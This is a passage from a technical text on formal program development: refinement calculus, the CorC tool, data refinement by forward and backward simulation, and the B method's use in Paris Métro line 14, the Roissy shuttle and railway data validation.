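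Leaving out the variant is more dangerous, because the rest of the proof may succeed. If the developer writes r ≠ q as the loop guard and proves only partial correctness, the body still preserves Inv. The exit condition r = q contradicts the r < q in Inv, and a contradiction implies any postcondition. Every remaining obligation is therefore provable, but only because the loop never exits. With N = 40, it reaches r = 6 and q = 7, calculates m = 6, assigns 6 to r and repeats this for ever. Using q − r as the variant exposes the mistake, because it stays at 1 when it should decrease.

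A correct step can also produce an infeasible specification. The developer might strengthen the postcondition to r ≥ 0 ∧ r² = N, which the law allows because an exact root satisfies the original postcondition. But 40 has no exact root, so no program can meet the new specification. No obligation has failed, so the developer notices the problem only through the feasibility test or after a long lack of progress. Morgan and colleagues give a smaller example. To set x to 0, a developer decides that the last statement will be x := y. The remaining task is x:[true, y = 0], which requires making y zero without changing y. The calculation is correct, but the plan would work only if y were in the frame.

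### CorC and its looser variants

Doing this by hand means copying long formulas from step to step. CorC, the construction tool from the student experiment described earlier, does the copying and most of the proving. Its users start from {P} S {Q}, where S is a gap in the program, which they fill by dragging rules onto a diagram. Bordis lists eight main rules: skip (do nothing), assignment, composition, selection, repetition, method call, weakening a precondition and strengthening a postcondition. For each step, CorC writes the side condition to a file and passes it to the prover KeY. The step's border turns green if the proof succeeds and red if it fails.

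These are largely Morgan's laws in different notation, but the rule for loops is stricter. The user has to supply an invariant and a variant, and CorC checks that P implies the invariant, that the invariant and the negated guard imply Q, that the body preserves the invariant, and that the variant decreases without becoming negative. These checks therefore tend to expose a weak invariant at the loop itself. In *Correctness-by-Construction*, Bordis, Runge and colleagues contrast CorC's small set of rules with the very large set in ArcAngel, a tool based on Morgan's calculus.

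Bordis's 2025 thesis extends CorC to classes, inheritance and interfaces, and lets developers import Java methods and export proved ones. It also adds automatic testing after specification, so that developers can find gross errors before attempting a proof. The object-oriented version still cannot construct concurrent programs or specify exceptions.

Runge and colleagues propose blocks that allow larger steps. A block has its own precondition P′ and postcondition Q′ and may fill a gap {P} S {Q} if P implies P′ and Q′ implies Q. The developer can write any sequence of statements inside the block, including further blocks, and KeY checks the whole sequence as if it were a separate method. In the square root program, one block could replace steps 6 to 11. KeY would check the three statements of the loop body together, and the developer would not have to write Mid.

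Their other variant, TraitCbC, uses traits instead of special refinement rules. Traits are collections of methods that a programmer can combine into classes. A gap in the program is a call to a method that has a specification but no body yet. The programmer writes the body in another trait, a verifier proves it correct, and combining the traits triggers a check that the two specifications fit together. In one example, a method for finding the largest element of a list calls two unwritten methods, one to read the first element and one to find the maximum of the rest. A method for finding the smallest element can later reuse the first-element method without a new proof. Programmers keep their usual language constructs, but the size of each step now depends on their own discipline.

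### Experiments with construction and post-hoc verification

To test the block rules, Runge and colleagues recruited five people who already knew CorC. Each had 30 minutes to find the largest element of a list and another 30 to sort a list containing only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, using blocks for one task and not the other. All five solved both tasks. They found the blocks useful but generally took longer with them, perhaps because the editor was unfamiliar. The researchers also noticed that the work became much harder whenever a participant had to change the specification partway through. Five participants are too few to show whether blocks save time, and the study could not include beginners, who would first have had to learn CorC.

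Bordis summarises two studies with 23 students in total, including the ten in the experiment described earlier. The second study took place online in 2021 and had the same design. In both, weak loop invariants often kept students from verifying correct programs in time. Most preferred CorC because its feedback was more detailed and made faults easier to find. A minority preferred KeY, whose Java syntax they already knew.

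Bordis also compares the tools on three small Java systems with 40 methods of between one and 20 lines. CorC proved all 40, while KeY on its own proved 34 automatically. The last two columns cover only the methods that both tools proved:

| System | Methods | Proved with CorC | Proved with KeY alone | Average proof time with CorC | Proof steps with CorC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.6% longer | 24% fewer |
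| Email | 12 | 12 | 8 | 18% shorter | 24% fewer |
| Elevator | 18 | 18 | 17 | 24% longer | 29% more |

CorC was faster on 22 methods and KeY on 12. Bordis concludes that neither approach is generally more efficient. This result weakens the earlier finding that CorC needed less proof effort on single algorithms.

The six extra proofs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because CorC received intermediate conditions that KeY did not, and the comparison leaves out the time spent writing them. A developer can give a post-hoc verifier extra assertions too, and these might have closed some of the gap. Bordis also imported the three systems' existing code into CorC and divided it into refinement steps, so the experiment tests whether dividing a proof helps the prover. It cannot show whether people write better programs when they start from the specification, which is the main claim for construction.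 The student experiments come closer to testing that, but only on very small tasks.

### Are the steps too small to be practical?

The square root program took eleven steps for about eight lines of code, so a developer might reasonably doubt that anyone could write a large system this way. Runge (2023), in *Correctness-by-Construction for Correct and Secure Software Systems*, gives three reasons why correctness-by-construction has not become established for critical software: its rules are rigid and fine-grained, it lacks tools, and it lacks a way to construct programs with properties such as secure information flow.

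Morgan and colleagues compare using only the basic laws to calculating derivatives from first principles, and they expect developers to collect more powerful laws as they gain experience. For example, the University of Southampton's *Refinement Laws* includes a law that puts an assignment in front of a specification in one step, whereas the basic laws need a composition and then an assignment. Using combined steps like this, Morgan and colleagues derive Euclid's algorithm in four steps.

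Small steps also add less proof work than one might expect from their number. Only five of the eleven obligations in the square root derivation involve arithmetic (steps 2, 4, 8, 10 and 11), and an automatic prover can discharge all five easily. Post-hoc verification needs the same invariant and variant, and it must establish much the same facts, namely that the invariant holds at the start, that each iteration preserves it, that it gives the result, and that the loop terminates. The main extra formula in the construction is Mid. Choosing the invariant is the hard part of either approach, and step size makes little difference to it. Researchers have begun to use language models to help with such choices.

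Short steps also make maintenance easier. Morgan and colleagues insist that developers keep the whole derivation, not just the final program, so that they can correct a mistake without introducing new ones. When a method's specification changes, CorC uses the saved derivation to mark the steps that depend on that specification as unproved, and the developer does not have to revisit the rest of each calling method.

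These replies are convincing for single algorithms. Larger programs raise other difficulties, such as replacing abstract data with arrays and pointers, which the laws in this section do not cover. Bordis recommends constructing a system's difficult algorithms, and testing the rest or verifying it afterwards. This is sensible, since a derivation is most useful where the code is short and the reasoning is hard.

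## Replacing abstract data with concrete data

The track specification keeps the occupied blocks in a set, but a controller's memory holds only bits. A developer must decide which bits represent which set, and rewrite Enter, Leave and Pick to work on those bits. This is data refinement, which replaces a program's variables together with every operation that uses them.

A developer can usually choose between several representations. For a spelling checker whose specification is a set of words, Woodcock and Davies consider a sorted list, which allows a binary search, and a tree that stores shared opening letters only once. For "and", "ant", "bee", "can" and "cat", the tree stores 11 letters instead of 15. The rest of the program does not depend on the choice, since it only calls the checker's operations.

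*Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) defines when one data type, a set of values with operations on them, refines another. A concrete type refines an abstract one if every program that uses the concrete type gives only results that the same program could have given with the abstract type. Nobody can check every possible program, so practical methods instead require a few proofs for each operation.

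### From abstraction functions to coupling invariants

Hoare's 1972 method has two ingredients. One is an invariant on the concrete data, which must hold after initialisation and after every operation. The other is an abstraction function, which maps each concrete value to the abstract value it stands for. If bit(k) is the kth of eight bits, counting from the left, the abstraction function for the track is

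occ = {k : Block | bit(k) = 1}.

The abstraction function maps 01001000 to {2, 5}. For each operation, the developer proves that updating the bits and then applying the function gives the same set as applying the function and then updating the set. For example, entering block 3 changes the bits to 01101000, which the function maps to {2, 3, 5}. Applying the function first gives {2, 5}, and adding 3 then gives {2, 3, 5} as well.

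Some designs have no function from concrete to abstract values. Woodcock and Davies specify a calculator that stores every number entered and reports the mean. Their design stores only the total and the count. The lists (2, 4) and (3, 3) both have total 6 and count 2, so no function can recover the list, yet the design is obviously correct. To handle such cases, He Jifeng and colleagues allow any relation between the two kinds of data, and merge Hoare's invariant into it. The resulting formula is the coupling invariant, which Z users call a retrieve relation. For the calculator, it equates the stored total with the sum of the list and the stored count with its length.

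### Forward simulation

Let R be the coupling invariant, and R′ the same formula for the values after an operation. AInit and AOp are the abstract initialisation and operation, CInit and COp are the concrete ones, and A′ stands for the abstract variables afterwards. Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock (1998), in *More Powerful Z Data Refinement*, set out the standard Z obligations, which are equivalent to these:

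| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | CInit ⇒ ∃ A′ • AInit ∧ R′ |
| Applicability | R ∧ pre AOp ⇒ pre COp |
| Correctness | R ∧ pre AOp ∧ COp ⇒ ∃ A′ • AOp ∧ R′ |

Initialisation requires every concrete starting state to correspond to some abstract starting state. By applicability, the concrete operation must work wherever the abstract one does. Correctness means that the abstract operation can match each concrete step, with the same inputs and outputs, and finish in a corresponding state. If all three hold, induction over the steps of a program shows that the abstract type could have produced everything the concrete type does. This is forward simulation, or downwards simulation in He and colleagues' terms. (Event-B has its own version of these obligations.)

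For the track, the concrete initialisation sets all eight bits to 0. Enter sets bit b? to 1, Leave sets it to 0, and Pick returns the lowest position whose bit is 0. The coupling invariant R is the equation for occ above.

- **Initialisation.** Eight zeros stand for ∅, which is the abstract starting value.
- **Enter.** Setting a bit works for any block, so applicability holds. For correctness, suppose b? ∉ occ. Afterwards the positions containing 1 are the old ones and b?, so they form occ ∪ {b?}. Taking this as occ′ satisfies both Enter and R′.
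- **Pick.** If occ ≠ Block, some bit is 0, so a lowest one exists and applicability holds. The bit at the returned position b! is 0, so R gives b! ∉ occ, as the specification requires. Neither the bits nor the set changes.

The proof for Leave is the same as for Enter, with removal instead of addition. With {2, 5} occupied, the specification allows Pick to return any free block, but the program's Pick always returns 1. In one step, the developer has changed the data representation and fixed a choice that the specification left open.

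Suppose that, to save memory, the program stores only n, the number of occupied blocks, with the coupling invariant n = #occ. Initialisation sets n to 0, Enter adds 1 and Leave subtracts 1, and their obligations all hold, but the correctness obligation for Pick fails. When n = 1, the occupied block could be any of the eight, so whichever block Pick returns, R allows an occ that contains it. No other version of Pick can fix this, because n doesn't record which blocks are occupied. If the program only had to report how many blocks are free, n would be enough, just as the total and count are enough for a mean.

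### A lottery that forward simulation cannot handle

Suppose a lottery with two numbers has two operations, Open and Reveal. In the specification, Open draws 1 or 2 and keeps it secret, and Reveal announces it. In the program, Open only records that the lottery is open, and Reveal draws the number and announces it. Anyone who sees only the announcements cannot tell the two lotteries apart, because both announce 1 or 2.

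The abstract lottery has three states, Closed, Holding 1 and Holding 2, while the concrete one has only Closed and Open. A coupling invariant must relate Open to Holding 1 or Holding 2. Whichever it relates, the concrete Reveal may announce the other number, which the abstract lottery cannot do from that state. Every coupling invariant therefore fails, although the refinement is valid.

Forward simulation starts from a corresponding abstract state and looks for a later one. Backward simulation, also called upwards simulation, starts from the later state and looks for an earlier one that could have led to it. Woodcock and Davies give these conditions, in which A stands for the abstract variables before the operation:

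| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | CInit ∧ R′ ⇒ AInit |
| Applicability | (∀ A • R ⇒ pre AOp) ⇒ pre COp |
| Correctness | (∀ A • R ⇒ pre AOp) ∧ COp ∧ R′ ⇒ ∃ A • R ∧ AOp |

For the lottery, let the two Closed states correspond to each other, and let Open correspond to both Holding 1 and Holding 2. Initialisation holds because the concrete Closed corresponds only to the abstract Closed. Applicability holds because each concrete operation works where its abstract counterpart does. For correctness, every concrete step and every corresponding final state needs a suitable predecessor:

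| Concrete step | Abstract state afterwards | Abstract state before |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Holding 1 | Closed |
| Open | Holding 2 | Closed |
| Reveal, announcing 1 | Closed | Holding 1 |
| Reveal, announcing 2 | Closed | Holding 2 |

Each row is a legal abstract step, so the late lottery refines the early one. Forward simulation proves that the early lottery also refines the late one, so the two are equivalent.

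The lottery that draws its number early and the one that draws it late are equivalent only to someone who cannot see their internal state. Woodcock and Davies make a similar point about Mastermind, in which one player sets a secret code and the other guesses it. A program could keep track of all the codes that fit its answers so far and choose one only when forced. This is cheating, but it refines a specification that picks the code at the start. The late lottery could likewise check which tickets people had bought and announce the other number. To prevent this, an operator must make the early draw observable, for example by having Open give an auditor a sealed copy of the number.

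An empty coupling invariant, under which no states correspond, satisfies all three backward conditions for any concrete operations that work in every state. He and colleagues rule this out with a condition on finalisation, the step that reads a program's results out of its data at the end. This condition implies that every concrete state corresponds to at least one abstract state.

Stepney and colleagues learned how much such details matter when they proved the design of a smartcard purse for electronic money correct. In their specification, a transfer succeeds or fails at once, but in the design two cards exchange messages, and the outcome may stay undecided until a late message arrives or is lost. Forward simulation failed for the same reason as in the lottery. Their first backward rules made the proofs suspiciously easy, and on toy examples the rules let them "prove" refinements that plainly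 did not hold. They had to rederive the theory and restore conditions that the forward rules had not needed.

Even with the corrected rules, the team needed an intermediate model between the two. The backward proof relied on facts about several cards at once, which no single card could store. The team put these facts into the intermediate model, reached it by backward simulation, and then used forward simulation to remove them.

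### Why the two methods are enough together

He and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this combination always suffices. If C refines A, there is an intermediate type B for which backward simulation shows that B refines A and forward simulation shows that C refines B. Each state of B is a set of states that A might be in. After Open, for example, B is in the single state {Holding 1, Holding 2}. B is deterministic and leaves all choices until the program reads its results. Boiten and Derrick (2010), in *Incompleteness of Relational Simulations in the Blocking Paradigm*, explain that the second half of the proof works because forward simulation can prove every refinement of a deterministic abstract type.

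The theorem assumes that both types offer the same operations and that every operation is total, meaning that it has some result in every state. It also requires a backward simulation to be finitary, meaning that each concrete state corresponds to only finitely many abstract ones. Suppose an abstract counter starts at any whole number and counts down to zero, reporting "more" until it reports "done". A concrete version stores no number and can give either report each time. If its running state corresponds to every whole number, a backward simulation can match each step, because n could have come from n + 1. A program that waits for "done" always finishes with the abstract counter but may wait forever with the concrete one. The finitary condition rules out this simulation.

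Z operations are often partial, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Boiten and Derrick confirm that the two methods are still complete together on the usual reading, in which anything may happen outside an operation's precondition. The methods are not complete together if an operation cannot take place outside its precondition, and Boiten and Derrick give a counterexample to an earlier published theorem on this point. The intermediate type would need states in which an operation might or might not have been refused, which types of this kind do not have.

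Paul Gardiner and Carroll Morgan later found a single complete rule that needs no intermediate type. It replaces the relation between states with a predicate transformer, which turns conditions on the abstract data into conditions on the concrete data. Derrick (2000) restated the idea for Z in *A single complete refinement rule for Z*, using possibility mappings, in which a concrete state can correspond to a set of abstract states. The concrete Open then corresponds to the set {Holding 1, Holding 2}, and announcing 2 is acceptable because one member of the set allows it. TLA+ users handle late choices by adding prophecy variables. The single rule is more elegant, but forward simulation is simpler and is enough when the program makes its choices no later than the specification.

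### Calculating the concrete program

So far the developer has had to invent each concrete operation and then prove it correct. Morgan and colleagues calculate it from the abstract one. Let a be the abstract variables, c the concrete ones, I the coupling invariant and x any other variables the statement may change. Then

a,x:[pre, post] becomes c,x:[∃ a • I ∧ pre, ∃ a • I ∧ post].

This is the most general answer, because any other correct replacement refines it. If the coupling invariant defines the abstract data as a function of the concrete data, the calculation reduces to substitution. Let set(bit) be the set of positions containing 1, and let the logical constant X be the initial value of occ. Enter is

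occ:[b ∉ occ ∧ occ = X, occ = X ∪ {b}],

and substituting set(bit) for occ gives

bit:[b ∉ set(bit) ∧ set(bit) = X, set(bit) = X ∪ {b}].

The assignment law refines this to bit[b] := 1. The same substitution turns Pick into b:[set(bit) ≠ Block, b ∉ set(bit)], which means "if some bit is 0, find one". The developer can strengthen the postcondition so that every earlier bit is 1, and derive a loop:

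```
b := 1;
do bit[b] = 1 → b := b + 1 od
```

The invariant is that 1 ≤ b ≤ 8 and every bit before b is 1, and the variant is 8 − b. The precondition guarantees that the loop reaches a 0 before it passes the last bit.

Initialisation needs the same care. Morgan and colleagues calculate a version of the mean calculator with total s and count n, and consider a Clear operation that does nothing if the collection is already empty, which in the concrete version means n = 0. If the program started with s = 1 and n = 0, Clear would leave s at 1, and entering 4 would give a mean of 5. The calculated initialisation prevents this by requiring s = 0 whenever n = 0.

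Some obvious replacements are correct only in context. In an example from Morgan and colleagues, an abstract program adds up a collection of numbers by repeatedly taking any number x not yet counted, adding it to the sum and recording it as counted. The concrete program walks through an array, and n is the number of elements counted so far. The step that records x should become n := n + 1, but this is right only if x is the next array element, a condition that can't be stated using the abstract variables. Morgan and colleagues therefore use a guarded command that performs n := n + 1 if x = a[n] and is a miracle otherwise. They then move the guard back through the program to the assignment x := a[n], which makes the guard true, so they can delete it.

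The developer can also replace the set gradually, by first adding the bits alongside it and making every operation update both. The developer then rewrites each test and output to use the bits. Once occ appears only in assignments to itself, the developer can delete it. Morgan and colleagues prove that this older technique, which programmers had treated as separate, is a sequence of ordinary data refinements.

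*Prespecification in data refinement* (Hoare, He and Sanders, 1987) gives corresponding calculations for relations. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that calculation shifts the proof work to simplifying the results, which can be "fearsome collections of formulae" for larger data structures. Calculation is therefore most attractive when the coupling invariant is an equation for the abstract data, as it is for the bits.

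### Choosing the data and the coupling invariant

It is usually best to keep the abstract data until the next design step depends on the representation, because sets are easier to reason about than arrays. For example, a designer must choose a representation in bits before writing Pick's scan. A large change is easier in stages. Woodcock and Davies first turn a set of people in a building into a list in order of arrival, and introduce the array later.

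To find a coupling invariant, the developer can take a few concrete values and write down what each one stands for. The invariant should also include any facts about the concrete data that the operations rely on. Suppose the track program keeps a queue of free blocks, and the coupling invariant is that occ contains the blocks that are not in the queue. Pick returns the front of the queue, Enter removes the first copy of a block, and Leave adds a block at the back. The correctness proof for Enter fails because the invariant allows the queue 3, 3, 7. Removing one 3 leaves the other, so block 3 still appears to be free.

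The program is correct, since such a queue never arises, but the coupling invariant is too weak to prove it. Adding "no block appears twice" to the invariant repairs the proof. Leave preserves this property, because a block that a train is leaving was occupied and so was not in the queue.

A coupling invariant that is too strong causes a different failure. If the developer also requires the queue to be in ascending order, Leave(2) turns 3, 7 into 3, 7, 2, and no abstract state corresponds to the result. The strongest possible coupling invariant is "false". The applicability and correctness conditions for forward simulation then hold trivially, because they assume the invariant, and only the initialisation check fails. A developer who skips that check because it looks trivial can therefore accept an incorrect refinement.

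At the other extreme, the coupling invariant "true" makes every concrete state correspond to every abstract one. On the track, Pick exposes the problem, because it returns a block number that may be wrong. Without Pick, no operation would have an output, and a program that stored nothing would refine the specification. Stepney and colleagues point out that a proof of such a refinement is valid but worthless. Their own specification recorded the total value lost in failed transfers, which no single card could report. They used finalisation to compare this total with the cards' combined logs, so that the proof covered the total.

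When a correctness proof fails, it is most useful to ask whether the program can reach the counterexample. If it cannot, as with the queue 3, 3, 7, the coupling invariant needs strengthening. If it can, either the concrete data omits information that an operation needs, as with the count of occupied blocks, or the program makes a choice later than the specification does. For a late choice, the developer can use backward simulation or, if the customer agrees, rewrite the specification so that it chooses later too. Rewriting the specification often takes less work, and forward simulation then suffices.

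A data refinement can also be reused. Woodcock and Davies prove that if one type refines another, an indexed collection of the first refines the corresponding collection of the second. For a railway with 40 sections of eight blocks, the proof for the bits therefore has to be done for only one section.

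## The B method and railway control software

Siemens engineers used Abrial's B method to write control software for the shuttle at Roissy airport, near Paris. They faced almost the same problem as in the track example. Their specification contained a set called occupied_blocks, and their program stored it as an array of Boolean values. The method's tools prove most of the obligations automatically. Since the 1990s, railway suppliers have used B for programs of more than 100,000 lines.

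### From abstract machine to code

A B development begins with an abstract machine, which declares variables, an invariant and operations. Refinements replace the machine's data or settle choices that its operations leave open. The last refinement is the implementation, which can use only B0, the part of B that resembles an ordinary programming language. B0 has assignments, branches, loops, arrays and bounded integers, but no sets or nondeterminism. A translator turns the B0 into Ada or C.

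Here is a machine with the Enter operation for the eight-block track:

```
MACHINE Track
VARIABLES occ
INVARIANT occ ⊆ 1..8
INITIALISATION occ := ∅
OPERATIONS
  enter(blk) =
    PRE blk ∈ 1..8 ∧ blk ∉ occ
    THEN occ := occ ∪ {blk}
    END
END
```

As in Morgan's calculus, the writer states the precondition, and the tool generates an obligation to prove that it is strong enough for the operation to preserve the invariant. B does not require a proof that an operation is feasible, because an infeasible operation has no implementation.

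The implementation stores the set as an array:

```
IMPLEMENTATION Track_i
REFINES Track
CONCRETE_VARIABLES bit
INVARIANT
  bit ∈ 1..8 → BOOL ∧
  occ = bit⁻¹[{TRUE}]
INITIALISATION bit := (1..8) × {FALSE}
OPERATIONS
  enter(blk) =
    BEGIN bit(blk) := TRUE END
END
```

The first part of the invariant requires bit to hold TRUE or FALSE for each block. The second part is the coupling invariant, which B users call the gluing invariant. In it, bit⁻¹[{TRUE}] is the set of blocks marked TRUE. Siemens used the same formula at Roissy, with longer names.

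The two components lead to these obligations. In the fourth row, bit ⊕ {blk ↦ TRUE} means the array bit with position blk set to TRUE.

| Source | What somebody must prove | Formula for the track |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, initialisation | The first values satisfy the invariant | ∅ ⊆ 1..8 |
| Machine, enter | The operation preserves the invariant | occ ⊆ 1..8 ∧ blk ∈ 1..8 ∧ blk ∉ occ ⇒ occ ∪ {blk} ⊆ 1..8 |
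| Implementation, initialisation | The first concrete values correspond to abstract ones | ∅ = ((1..8) × {FALSE})⁻¹[{TRUE}] |
| Implementation, enter | The new array corresponds to the new set | If both invariants and the precondition hold, then occ ∪ {blk} = (bit ⊕ {blk ↦ TRUE})⁻¹[{TRUE}] |
| Implementation, array access | The index is within bounds | blk ∈ 1..8 |
| Any B operation that calls enter | The precondition holds at the call | blk ∈ 1..8 ∧ blk ∉ occ |

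Let I be the machine's invariant, J the gluing invariant, P the precondition, S the abstract operation and T the concrete one. For operations without outputs, the general refinement obligation is

I ∧ J ∧ P ⇒ wp(T, ¬wp(S, ¬J)).

wp(S, ¬J) means that every outcome of S makes J false, so ¬wp(S, ¬J) means that some outcome of S satisfies J. The formula therefore requires T to terminate, and S to have a matching outcome for each outcome of T. This is forward simulation, so a developer using B cannot prove the lottery refinement from the previous section without first rewriting the specification.

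These obligations catch mistakes that a type checker misses. If the writer typed 1..9 instead of 1..8 in the precondition, the second obligation would fail for block 9. Because B0 numbers are bounded, the tool also generates obligations to rule out overflow. The square root program derived earlier would fail these overflow checks because its proof relies on unlimited whole numbers. With 32-bit integers, its first calculation of m² overflows for every N from 92,681 up.

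The translated body of `enter` is a single assignment and does not test whether the block is already occupied. The test would be redundant inside the B program, because each call has a proof obligation to show that the block is free. Calls from handwritten code have no such obligation, so engineers must check them by review and testing.

### Composing machines

An implementation can import other machines and call their operations. Its proof relies only on the specifications of the imported machines, each of which has its own refinements and implementation. Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, notes that this structure keeps the proof obligations tractable and lets developers safely reuse a machine's code. The SEES clause lets a component read a machine's data without changing it, so two components cannot unexpectedly overwrite the same variable.

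*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of a typical program for automatic train protection, which applies the emergency brake when a train goes too fast. One top-level operation runs in every cycle, and its implementation imports 55 components. The project has 233 machines, 46 intermediate refinements and 213 implementations. Developers therefore refine most machines to code in one step, compared with eleven steps in the square root derivation. B developers keep each proof manageable mainly by dividing the program into many small machines.

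Developers using B have to decide how abstract to make the top-level specification. Lecomte and colleagues specify the cycle operation with a nondeterministic postcondition. They argue that if the specification already contained the algorithm, the proof would only compare the algorithm with a copy of itself.

### What the prover does and what people do

Atelier B, the main industrial tool for B, has a prover that applies about 2,600 inference rules. Lecomte (2024), in *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems*, says that its developers froze it in 1998 because changing it would have broken the interactive proofs that users had saved. CLEARSY, the French company that maintains Atelier B, has instead added links to outside provers, including Alt-Ergo and Z3. It also continues to make small improvements for users with many saved proofs. For example, its *Release Notes Atelier B Professional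 Edition 25.05* (2025) lists an option to sort these proofs by estimated computational effort so that they replay faster.

When the prover fails to prove an obligation, the engineer first has to find out whether it is true. If it is, the engineer can guide the proof, for instance by splitting it into cases or suggesting a value, or add a mathematical rule, which the prover may then apply to other obligations.

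Adding rules is risky because a prover that accepts one false rule can "prove" a wrong program correct. For example, the plausible rule (S \ {a}) ∪ {a} = S holds only if a is in S. With S = {2, 5} and a = 3, the left side is {2, 3, 5}. Every added rule therefore needs its own proof. Atelier B has a second tool for this, the predicate prover, which also proved 80% of the main prover's own rules. In the typical train protection program, engineers added 3,000 rules. Tools proved 85% of them, leaving about 450 for people to prove by hand.

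### Protection against hardware faults

A proof about a B program assumes that the computer executes the program as written, but memory and processors can fail. European standards rank railway functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. Lecomte puts the target for the highest level, SIL 4, at about one catastrophic failure in 10,000 years. Proved software alone cannot meet this target, so suppliers build computers that detect their own faults.

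Météor, the control system for Paris Métro line 14, used coded processors, which store each value in a redundant form. A simple code multiplies every number by a constant such as 97. The computer stores 5 as 485 and 3 as 291, and adding them gives 776, which is 97 × 8. If a fault flips one bit, the stored number changes by a power of two and is no longer a multiple of 97. This simple code does not detect when the processor reads the wrong variable or a value from an earlier cycle, so railway systems add a signature for each variable and a date for each cycle.

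Redundant execution is the other common protection. The CLEARSY Safety Platform, a small computer for railway functions, runs four copies of a function on two microcontrollers. Different translation chains produce the copies from the same B model, so a mistake in one compiler is likely to make their outputs disagree. The platform can then switch its outputs to a safe state, which usually means stopping the trains, a simple option that an aircraft in flight doesn't have.

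### Météor

B's first large application was the control software for Paris metro line 14, the first fully driverless line run by the Paris transport authority, RATP. The project grew out of SACEM, a train protection system that entered service on the Paris RER line A in the late 1980s. Engineers had applied formal methods to SACEM after writing the software, but for line 14 RATP wanted formal development from specification to code. The supplier was Matra Transport International, which later became part of Siemens. The line opened in October 1998 with seven stations and 19 trains, which could run 85 seconds apart.

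Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, describe the system from RATP's side. Sensors detect trains on sections called track circuits, but these have a minimum length, which limits how close together trains can run. The software therefore divides each track circuit into virtual blocks. In every cycle, it uses the sensor readings, the positions that trains report and the results of the previous cycle to work out which virtual blocks may be occupied.

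The safety software had 1,150 B components and about 115,000 lines of B. The developers proved all 27,800 of its proof obligations. In *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) report that tools proved more than 90% automatically and people proved 8.1%, or about 2,250. Leuschel gives the automatic share as 83%. The generated Ada came to 86,000 lines, or about 150,000 with the track data.

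Matra dropped unit and integration tests for this software and kept functional tests. RATP did not rely on Matra's proofs but built its own models of the safety functions with different methods, and used these models to choose tests and check the results. Boulanger, in *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, counts 23 models and 5,000 tests on a real-time simulator.

Accounts of the defects differ. Lecomte and colleagues write that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, whether in functional validation, integration, on-site testing or operation. Boulanger reports that during validation RATP made 400 safety remarks on the software specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety software, and that the safety-critical ones were corrected before the final release. The accounts are compatible if RATP found the anomalies before the proof was finished, or if the software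 met its B specification but the specification did not match the requirements. Boulanger does not break the anomalies down, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

The operating record is more impressive. According to Leuschel, the software was still at version 1.0 in 2021 and had caused no known problem. The proofs deserve much of the credit, as do RATP's tests and the careful work on the specifications. Lecomte's *The Big Picture* (2021) attributes Météor's success to the effort spent at system level, and contrasts Météor with a train controller that engineers had reconstructed from older wired logic. That controller's software was fully proved, but trains could not stop precisely at stations because the specification was wrong.

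### The Roissy shuttle

The Roissy project tried to keep the benefits of Météor's process while controlling its cost. Badeau and Amelot (2005), in *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, describe its wayside control unit, the safety computer beside the track. The team first wrote an abstract model that followed the written specification closely, using sets and functions where ordinary code would use arrays and loops. They strengthened this model with safety properties, one of which required occupied_blocks to contain every block that the detection data marked as occupied.

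Siemens tools then generated most of the refinements. One rule turned each set of blocks into a Boolean array, and others turned set operations into loops. Engineers added rules where the tools could not proceed. The tools generated 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B. The resulting code was about 10% less efficient, which the team accepted because development cost much less. The rules' output still had to pass the refinement proofs.

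| | Météor | Roissy wayside unit | Typical train protection program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 184,000 | 101,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 | – |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,600 | 23,000 |
| Share proved automatically | Over 90% | 97% | 83% |
| Obligations proved interactively | About 2,250 | 1,400 | About 3,900 |

All three projects had 228 to 242 proof obligations per thousand lines of B, so the number of proofs grew roughly in proportion to the amount of B. The amount of manual work depended much more on how well automation suited the model than on its size. Roissy had over 50% more obligations than Météor but fewer interactive proofs.

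The 97% figure slightly overstates how much of the proof was automatic, because it includes about 2,000 obligations that the tool proved using 61 general proof scripts, which people had to write first. Without these, the automatic share is 92%. The team also added 290 proof rules. The predicate prover validated 243 of them, and engineers validated 27 with some help from tools and the remaining 20 by hand.

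Badeau and Amelot also break down the project's labour. The abstract model took 55% and the concrete model 24%, while preparation, management and finishing work took the rest. Proof made up 29% of the work on the abstract model and 46% on the concrete one, or about 27% of the whole project. Analysing the written specification and asking questions about it took another 18%. Engineers also inspected the abstract model against the specification.

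The installed software was larger. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists a total of about 237,000 lines of safety-critical Ada and 75,000 proofs across two kinds of computer for the line that opened in April 2007.

Siemens later used B for New York's Canarsie line, where equipped and unequipped trains shared the track. Essamé and Dollé (2006) concluded in *B in Large-Scale Projects* that B was cheaper than conventional development from specification through validation. This is believable for a company that already had trained staff, refinement tools and experience from Paris, but it does not show that a company's first B project would save money.

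### Checking the track data

Météor and its successors separate the program from the description of the line, so a supplier can prove a general program once and use it on many lines. The proofs depend on assumptions about each line's data. Suppose a program looks up the next block ahead of a train, and its proof assumes that no two blocks have the same successor. A B developer writes this assumption in a machine's PROPERTIES clause, next to the constants it describes. If the table for a new line wrongly gives block 5 as the successor of both block 3 and block 4, the proof does not apply to that line.

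Engineers used to check such data by hand. Lecomte and colleagues describe checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, which usually took more than six months while the data kept changing. Atelier B's prover handled large tables badly. ProB, a model checker from the University of Düsseldorf, works better because it can evaluate each rule on the actual values. If a rule is false, ProB lists the items that break it.

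CLEARSY's *Data validation in the Railways* reports an early trial by Siemens and the university on data for the San Juan metro. They loaded 23,000 lines of B from 79 files, and ProB checked 226 properties and 147 assertions in 17 minutes, finding four false formulas. Ter Beek and colleagues also describe an early Siemens test, in which engineers expected three errors in deliberately corrupted data and ProB found a fourth that manual review had missed. CLEARSY compares minutes of computation with about six months of manual validation. This comparison overstates the saving on a first project, because somebody must still write the rules, but later projects can reuse them.

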